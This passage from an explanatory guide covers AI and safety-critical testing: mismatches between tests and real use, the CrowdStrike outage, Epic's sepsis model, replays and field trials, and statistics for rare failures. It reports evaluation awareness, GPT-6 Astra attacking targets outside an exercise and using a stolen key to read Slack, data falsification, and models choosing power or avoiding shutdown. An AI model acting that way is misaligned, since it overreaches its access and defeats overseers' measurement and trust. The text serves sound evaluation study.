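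The results were weaker on another task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but differences in testing and repair explained only about 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. All the agents were Claude models, and they were building software rather than reviewing it.

Still, a review leader could easily divide the work in the same way. Anthropic's search had each copy of the model concentrate on one file, which is better for finding memory errors than flaws that arise between components. If the leader of the emergency-call review splits the code among eight agents, the duplicate filter and the ranking tool may go to different agents, and each could correctly report that its part works. The leader could have a ninth agent follow calls through the whole system, from the first ring to the ambulance's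 arrival, and let it reopen any part the others have passed.

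## Building the test: when test conditions differ from use

A test can run an emergency call through every part of the system and still miss a flaw because the test conditions aren't much like a real night in the control room. The recording may be clearer, the queue shorter or the dispatcher less tired. No test matches real use exactly, so a team has to find the differences and work out which could hide a serious flaw.

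### Comparing the test with real use

Comparing the test with real use requires two written descriptions, one of the test and one of an ordinary month of use. Both should cover the inputs, the users, the connected tools, the length of use, the load, and the information available to the system about its situation. The description of real use should come from logs and observation, such as sitting beside a dispatcher for a few night shifts. For each difference, the team then asks what flaw could cause trouble in use without showing up in the test. If there is a plausible answer, the team either changes the test or tells whoever approves the launch about the gap.

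For the emergency-call system, an invented comparison might look like this.

| Condition | In the test | In use | A flaw the difference could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clear recordings | Bad lines, sirens, callers who correct themselves | The tool ranks the call by the first symptom and ignores the correction |
| Users | Two engineers playing dispatchers | Dispatchers who have seen the tool be right all night | Dispatchers stop checking the ranking |
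| Connected tools | Telephone software with its duplicate filter off | The filter is on | News that a patient has got worse never reaches the tool |
| Length of use | 20-minute sessions | Weeks without a restart | Old calls pile up in memory and slow the ranking |
| Load | One call at a time | 60 calls in ten minutes after a motorway crash | New calls wait unranked at the bottom of the queue |
| What the system can tell | Every caller is named "Test Patient" | Real names and addresses | The tool treats records that look like tests differently |

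Testers often deliberately choose inputs that differ from real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model before its September release, describes sets of difficult conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. These sets are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates on them don't represent those in ordinary traffic. Unusually easy conversations would be more dangerous, because they would make the error rate look too low.

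The software connected to an AI system can greatly change its test score. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised software layer and 62.7% with the test's standard one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are valid, but a buyer needs the one measured with the software they will run.

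Test results can also depend on the instructions a model receives. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, caused an unwanted outcome such as an unauthorised payment in 18.8% of cases. When it was given a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy made little difference (3.4% without it and 3.0% with it). OpenAI's users get the policy by default. A company that built its own product on Sol without the policy could badly underestimate the risk if it relied on the 8.0% figure.

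Short tests missed failures in Microsoft's Bing Chat that developed over long conversations. OpenAI now tests its models in conversations about mental health and self-harm, using simulated users who react to the model's replies. It scores every reply, rather than only the last as in its standard tests, so a dangerous answer halfway through counts even if the conversation ends well. The remaining difference from real use is that simulated users may not write the way distressed people do.

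Recording the exact settings of a test also helps. Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. The underlying flaw had been on customers' computers for months and had passed several kinds of test.

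CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how. The company's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, between versions, by sending out small files of detection rules, which count as data, not code.

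In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule set a condition on the twenty-first.

None of CrowdStrike's tests needed a specific value in the last field. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases with hand-picked data, and every rule in that data had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field. The company also ran a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads, but with a rule written to match any possible value. The first few rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in the last field. They worked, which must have looked like good evidence that the design was sound.

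Another program, the Content Validator, checked each new file of rules before CrowdStrike sent it out. It compared the file with the definition, which specified 21 values, rather than with the sensor, which supplied only 20. The sensor had also passed Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests used only the rule files that existed at the time.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which set a real condition on the twenty-first field. The Content Validator approved them. When Windows next reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor looked for the twenty-first value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed the computer. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

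Even 12,000 test cases with a wildcard in the last field would have passed, just as the 12 did. The tests needed to cover what a rule-writer might put in each field after launch. CrowdStrike now has an automated test that sets a specific condition on each field in turn, and it tests every new rule before sending it out. It also added two checks that don't depend on anyone thinking of the right test. One compares the number of fields with the number of values when the company builds the sensor, and the other, inside the sensor, stops it from reading past the end of the list.

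### The Epic sepsis model

A medical AI model can fail in use without any programming error if the patients or working practices differ from those in the developer's test. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model on 38,455 past hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for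 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for results elsewhere.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. One is the model's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A high score that follows the order counts in the model's favor in a test on old records, but it gives a doctor on the ward no new information. The model may also have transferred poorly between hospitals, and the sepsis labels were not based on clinical criteria.

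Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tracked its performance over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model is better, but as of August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

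The hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than the intended 40% of cases. Even at each hospital's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

These figures leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, because such scores were unreliable. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A manager there who read only the AUC could easily assume it included them.

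The way the model is tested can also differ from the way staff use it. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to decide what to do about the current one. Many studies instead evaluate the model on one result per hospital stay, such as the patient's highest score. The second version's AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was calculated this way. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each prediction separately, by whether the patient developed sepsis later in the stay, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.83.

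### When a model recognises the test

Recent AI models can often tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The scenario may be too neat, or a company's files may contain only what the plot requires. Evaluation awareness matters for measurement if the model then behaves differently, which it can do without intending to deceive.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those runs and at rate *r*₂ in the others. The test then measures

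*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂,

while the rate in real use, where little looks like a test, will be close to *r*₂. If the model never misbehaves in the runs it recognises and does so in 1% of the others, a test it recognises half the time gives a rate of 0.5%. A test it recognises 95% of the time gives 0.05%, a twentieth of the true figure. Adding more runs doesn't help, since it only produces a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

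Anthropic found evidence of such a difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of cases and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness seems to explain only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made the model's ethical principles more prominent.

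Awareness of being evaluated has been common in some newer models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, one of its outside evaluators, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence either way, given the model's awareness of being evaluated and the short time available for testing.

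The rate doesn't rise with every model. Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 27.7% and 43%, suggest that the rate depends heavily on the tests and settings. In November, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes its approach. He may be right, but the earlier drop gives some reason for doubt.

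All these percentages except Anthropic's come from what a model writes in its reasoning. A model might recognise a test without writing that it has, so nobody really knows *a*. Analysts sometimes discard the runs in which the model mentions a test and analyse the rest. This is worth doing, but the model may have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs too. Those runs may also come from less dramatic scenarios, where the model had less reason to misbehave.

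Awareness of being tested can also bias a result in the other direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

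If Astra attacks only when it rightly concludes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while reasoning as if it were in an exercise. The institute was still running experiments to find out how much Astra's belief that its environment was simulated influenced its behavior.

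### Replays, silent trials and field trials

One remedy is to build the test from real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another AI model simulated the connected tools' responses, so nothing the two models did affected real systems. An automated monitor then rated how serious any misbehaviour was.

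Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Failures this rare, about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra, would be hard to find in a small set of invented scenarios. At that rate, a replay of 1,000 tasks would on average have produced fewer than one such failure.

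To check how realistic the replay was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though the original traffic came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the two models therefore looks fairly solid, at least as far as written awareness goes, but the absolute rates are less certain.

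A replay needs stored conversations, copies of the files people were working on and a convincing imitation of every connected tool. For the emergency-call system, it would also need recordings full of patients' medical details. A replay misses whatever the old records don't contain, and an entirely new kind of product has no past traffic to replay. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the company warns that its replay results are a better guide to internal use than to public use. Because the replay began at the last turn, it also couldn't show where Astra might have led a conversation from the start.

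In a silent trial, the new system runs on live data alongside the existing process, and staff record its output without acting on it. The emergency-call tool could rank real calls for two weeks while dispatchers worked as usual, without seeing its rankings. This would expose it to bad lines, the real duplicate filter and a busy Saturday night without putting patients at risk. Most of the work is in checking the results. If the tool and the dispatchers disagreed on 8% of 3,000 calls, and a doctor needed ten minutes to review each disagreement, the review would take 40 hours. It would still miss calls on which the tool and the dispatchers agreed but were both wrong.

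A silent trial isn't always possible. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. So the new version sent alerts while the old one ran in the background. This may have made the new version look better than it was, because an alert could prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The share of patients who met the definition didn't change after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

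A silent trial also leaves users out of the test, so it can't show whether dispatchers would trust the ranking too much, or ignore it after a run of false alarms. Silent trials suit systems that give one judgement at a time better than AI agents, because each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next.

A limited field trial brings the users back into the test. One control room might use the tool on weekday mornings, with the old process ready and a supervisor who can switch the tool off. This is the most realistic of the three remedies, but also the only one in which a missed flaw can hurt somebody, so it makes sense to run it last. It needs extra staff and covers only the places and hours in the trial. Michigan could not have learned where to set its sepsis threshold from a good month at Emory, and a month of quiet mornings may not include a motorway crash.

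A very small trial is enough to reveal some flaws, though. Computers running CrowdStrike's software crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant activity, so testing the new rules on a few ordinary machines would probably have revealed the problem quickly. The company has since begun to release new rules in stages.

Comparing test conditions with use can help a team choose between these remedies. If the inputs are the main difference, a replay may be enough. If the load or connected tools differ, the team needs a silent trial, and if it doubts how people will respond, it needs a field trial. A team without the resources for any of these can at least load the queue with 60 simulated calls at once, turn on the duplicate filter and give callers different names instead of naming them all "Test Patient".

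## Deciding when to stop: what a test without failures shows

Suppose the emergency-call team has made its test as realistic as it can, run 3,000 calls through the system and seen no dangerous ranking. Whether to keep testing depends partly on what these clean results show, which is less than many people would guess.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one call. It then handles a single call correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the calls are independent, it handles *n* of them in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely when *p* is large, so statisticians ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean run to happen only one time in 20:

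(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. An ambulance service that takes 1,000 calls a day could therefore still get a dangerous ranking every day. A chatbot with the same test record and 10 million uses a day could fail 10,000 times daily.

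The real rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is a different quantity, and nobody can calculate it without assuming, before the test, how likely different rates are. With no failures in *n* tests, the limit for 99% confidence is 4.6/*n*. With one failure, the limit for 95% confidence is about 4.7/*n*.

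The rule also holds only if the test calls resemble real ones and someone notices every failure. If the doctors who check the rankings recognise only half of the dangerous ones, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. Near-copies among the tests weaken the result too. If an engineer made the 3,000 calls by rewording 100 originals, and the system tends to get all the versions of a call right or all of them wrong, the team has closer to 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

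### Failures too rare to test for

The rule also implies that showing a failure rate below *p* requires 3/*p* tests without a failure. A target of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 tests, which is manageable, but the number soon becomes impractical as the target gets lower.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were about the same as for human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive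 that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers on that measure.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one fatal crash, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell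 into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo collected these miles in its taxi service, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to launch.

Aviation has much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

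Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That rate means an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

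Engineers sometimes hope to shorten the wait by extrapolating. They remove each fault as it appears and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program from an earlier experiment, whose chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the twenty-third to appear would take about 340,000 years.

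Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

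Systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years of testing. But a person or program must also judge whether each answer is right. If a doctor must judge every ranking, fast computers won't speed up the emergency-call test much.

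Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that computers have improved enough since 1993 to make very long simulated tests feasible. They say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers works. A billion simulated hours won't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. They also reject the idea, often attributed to them, that nobody can support a claim stricter than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

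### Using evidence from before the test

In practice, people know quite a lot about a system before testing starts, but the calculations so far have ignored this knowledge. People may have analysed the design, proved that parts of it are correct or used a similar system for years. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include such knowledge by first estimating how likely different failure rates are, then updating those probabilities as the test results come in.

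Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed, but it has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. An assessor who concludes after the same test that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure must have more or less believed that before the test started.

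*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious version for self-driving cars. The assessor only has to state, for example, 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, rather than a complete set of probabilities, which few people could justify. The method fills in the rest with the least favourable assumptions, which in this case are that the car is either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or very slightly more dangerous.

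The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A car with a death rate of *x* per mile drives *n* miles without a death with probability of about e⁻ˣⁿ. If *h* is the human rate and *g* is the goal, a clean run multiplies the odds by e⁽ʰ⁻ᵍ⁾ⁿ, and

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*h* − *g*) ≈ 69 million miles.

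This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But an assessor who starts with 10% confidence must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could come from a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and that engineers can check by conventional methods. It is harder to justify that confidence for a large AI model with no such backup. A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it appears. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all ten projects where it was used, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success on the next project is 11/12. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high for an aircraft.

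Updates require further testing. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company then installs new software. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more clean miles to make the same claim about it. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the original 90% belief was about that version and the assessor has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. A company that replaces the model in its emergency-call tool every few months might never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

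### Estimating how many flaws are left

When a review does find flaws, their pattern gives some information about the flaws it missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on flaws if two teams search the same system separately.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 must be 30% of the total, so the total is

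20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, which leaves about 21 undiscovered. The figure is rough. With five flaws in common the estimated total would be 60, and with seven it would be 43, so the estimate depends on who decides whether two reports describe the same flaw.

A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to find the same flaws, and this overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. Take the earlier example, in which half the flaws are easy, with a 60% chance that a given reviewer finds each one, and half are hard, with a 6% chance. If the system has 100 flaws, two such reviewers find about 33 each, with 18 in common, nearly all of them easy. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 60 flaws. The reviewers have found 48 between them, so the estimate implies that 12 are left, but the actual number is 52.

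The formula can also overestimate the total. If one reviewer is a security engineer and the other is a dispatcher with exactly opposite strengths, they would find only three or four of the same flaws, and the formula would give a total of about 300. Reviewers more often have similar backgrounds, so a team would do better to treat "21 left" as a minimum.

The review leader can take the place of the first team in the same calculation by planting flaws for reviewers to find. If reviewers find 60% of the planted flaws and 30 real ones, there may be about 50 real ones in total. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which the leader has no good way to check.

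### Estimating the chance of something new

The number of remaining flaws can be a poor guide to risk. Twenty flaws that each cause trouble once a century may matter less than one that causes it every week. The Good-Turing method, which came out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, instead estimates how likely the next test is to show a type of failure that nobody has seen yet.

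Dividing the number of failure types that appeared exactly once by the number of tests gives the approximate chance that the next test shows a new type. If five types appeared once each in 1,000 tests, that chance is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

Testers can use the failures they have seen to estimate how often unseen types will occur. Exactly five of the 1,000 tests showed a type of failure missing from the other 999, so a test picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being one of them. The next test is in almost the same position relative to the 1,000 already done, so its chance of showing a new type is also about 0.5%. On a system with 10 million uses a day, that comes to about 50,000 failures a day of types the testers never saw, even if the developer has repaired every type they did see.

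Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Each path that an input takes through the code counts as a species. Twelve hours into one fuzzing run, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a day, it was less than one in a million. Böhme calls this chance the residual risk. It is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, since most new paths are harmless. A researcher can use it to judge whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile.

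Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certification companies set maximum levels of residual risk. Assessors could also predict how far the risk would fall after a given number of further tests. This would be better than relying on an expert's feeling that the testing has gone on long enough.

But the result depends on what counts as a species. Counting the lines of code reached, for example, would have given no warning of the FFmpeg flaw, because automated tools had already run the faulty line. Grouping is even harder with an AI model. If the emergency-call tool ranks two patients with chest pain too low, one because of an accent and one because of a bad phone connection, testers could count these as one type of failure or two. Testers who split failures finely will see more types that appear once, and will get a higher estimate. They should agree on the grouping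 before they look at the results.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. Tests of a language model can provide more information because the model's answers are partly random. The same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular question gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They use these probabilities to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

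The researchers start by measuring the elicitation probability of each question in a test set of, say, 1,000. For a fixed harmful sentence this is quick even when the probability is tiny, because the model computes a probability for every word it might write next. They then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and look at how the probability rises from the top 1% of questions to the top 0.1%. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise in a straight line with log *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as hundred-year floods, gives some reason to expect this. They fit the line and extend it to much larger numbers of questions.

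Here is an invented example in which each tenfold increase in rarity halves the number of zeros:

| How rare the question is | Its chance of getting a harmful answer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who asked this model each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But among 100,000 similar questions, the worst one is forecast to produce a harmful answer about one in ten times it is asked.

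Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 generated questions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a developer feel safe. Their method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

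The difference was larger when they forecast how many questions would exceed an elicitation probability that hardly any had reached in the test. Forecasts from their method were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and those from the bell curve by a factor of thousands. They also forecast how often, in multiple-choice questions, a model given different background instructions would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points, but a model may act differently when it does real tasks.

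Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the chance of one particular sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers to 10,000 questions and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst question would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. Sampling complete answers comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it takes much more computation because each question needs 100 or more answers.

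They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 10,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is about 63%. A tester who looks only for questions that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

No one has checked these forecasts at the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most about a thousand times the size of their test sets, while popular models answer billions of questions a day. The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so a few unusual questions can shift them a lot. Finally, the researchers drew their test questions from the same source as the questions they were making predictions about, a match that a developer can only approximate.

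### Attackers who search for failures

All of these estimates treat the next input as a random draw from the same source as the tests. That is reasonable for callers with chest pain, but not for an attacker, who looks for inputs that cause failures.

Suppose that only one message in a trillion makes a system reveal its stored passwords. If testers sent a billion random messages, the system would probably pass every time, and they could correctly conclude from the rule of three that it fails on fewer than 3 in a billion random messages. But an attacker who works out which message reveals the passwords can send only that one, and the same system will then fail 100% of the time.

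The OpenBSD flaw described earlier went unreported through 27 years of ordinary use. Statistically, that was an excellent record, but it gave no protection once an AI model searched for flaws.

Researchers acknowledge that these estimates may not hold for stronger or more adaptive attackers. Böhme limits the security claim to attackers whose resources are no greater than the assessor's and whose fuzzers are no more efficient. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and note that real attackers may. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to their target could defeat most of the defences studied, although these defences had done well in fixed tests.

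Testers can also search for failures deliberately, as red teams do, but the results don't give a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones if testers look in the wrong place. It is more informative to report who searched, what access they had, how long they spent and what they found. These results also go out of date, because a flaw that would have taken an expert team months to find in 2024 may now take a cheap AI tool an afternoon.

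### Stopping rules and the claims they support

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending the testing. Each rule below supports a different claim, and some teams mistakenly follow one rule and then make a claim that another would have supported.

| The team stops when | What it can then claim |
|---|---|
| The time or money runs out | These people examined these parts for this many days |
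| *n* representative tests have passed without a failure | With 95% confidence, this version fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of ordinary uses |
| Two teams' lists suggest that fewer than five flaws are left | Few flaws remain of the kinds that these teams are able to find |
| The Good-Turing estimate falls below a chosen level | The next ordinary use is unlikely to show a new type of failure |
| The forecast for a year's questions stays below a chosen level | The worst of that many similar questions will probably stay near or below that level |
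| Skilled attackers use up a fixed budget and find nothing serious | Attackers with similar skills, access and money may well fail too |

The top row probably describes most reviews. Reviewers can honestly stop because the money has run out, but their report should then describe the work and leave out any failure rate.

Teams should choose the stopping rule before they see results, because it is easy to keep testing until the numbers look good. Suppose the emergency-call tool fails once in 1,000 calls. The team runs 3,000 calls, sees a few failures, makes a repair that doesn't work and runs 3,000 new calls. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures by luck. If the team keeps going, it has a better than even chance of getting a clean batch within 14 attempts, and if it reports only that batch, the record looks perfect. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce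 a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Teams should therefore report every batch, along with separate evidence that each repair worked.

It also helps to calculate how much testing the preferred claim would require before promising it. If the ambulance service takes 1,000 calls a day and will accept no more than one dangerous ranking a year, it needs a failure rate below 1 in 365,000. The rule of three then calls for about 1.1 million test calls without a failure. At two minutes of a doctor's time per call, that is about 36,500 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work. The team has the resources for only 3,000 calls, which, without a failure, would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Other evidence, such as a measurement of how often dispatchers catch a bad ranking on a busy night, would have to account for the remaining factor of 365.

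## Reporting warnings and deciding to launch

After testing, someone has to read the results and decide whether to launch. The launch often goes ahead even though people already know about a serious problem, or several people each know part of it.

Suppose three people each know part of a problem during the emergency-call review. A tester sees that a patient's rank did not change after a second call about him, and logs this as minor. A telephone engineer knows that the duplicate filter merges calls from the same address, as designed. A dispatcher casually mentions that the queue sometimes looks out of date. Someone with all three observations could see how a patient could die while waiting in eighth place. But the tester reports to the model team, the engineer reports to the telephone supplier, and the dispatcher files no report.

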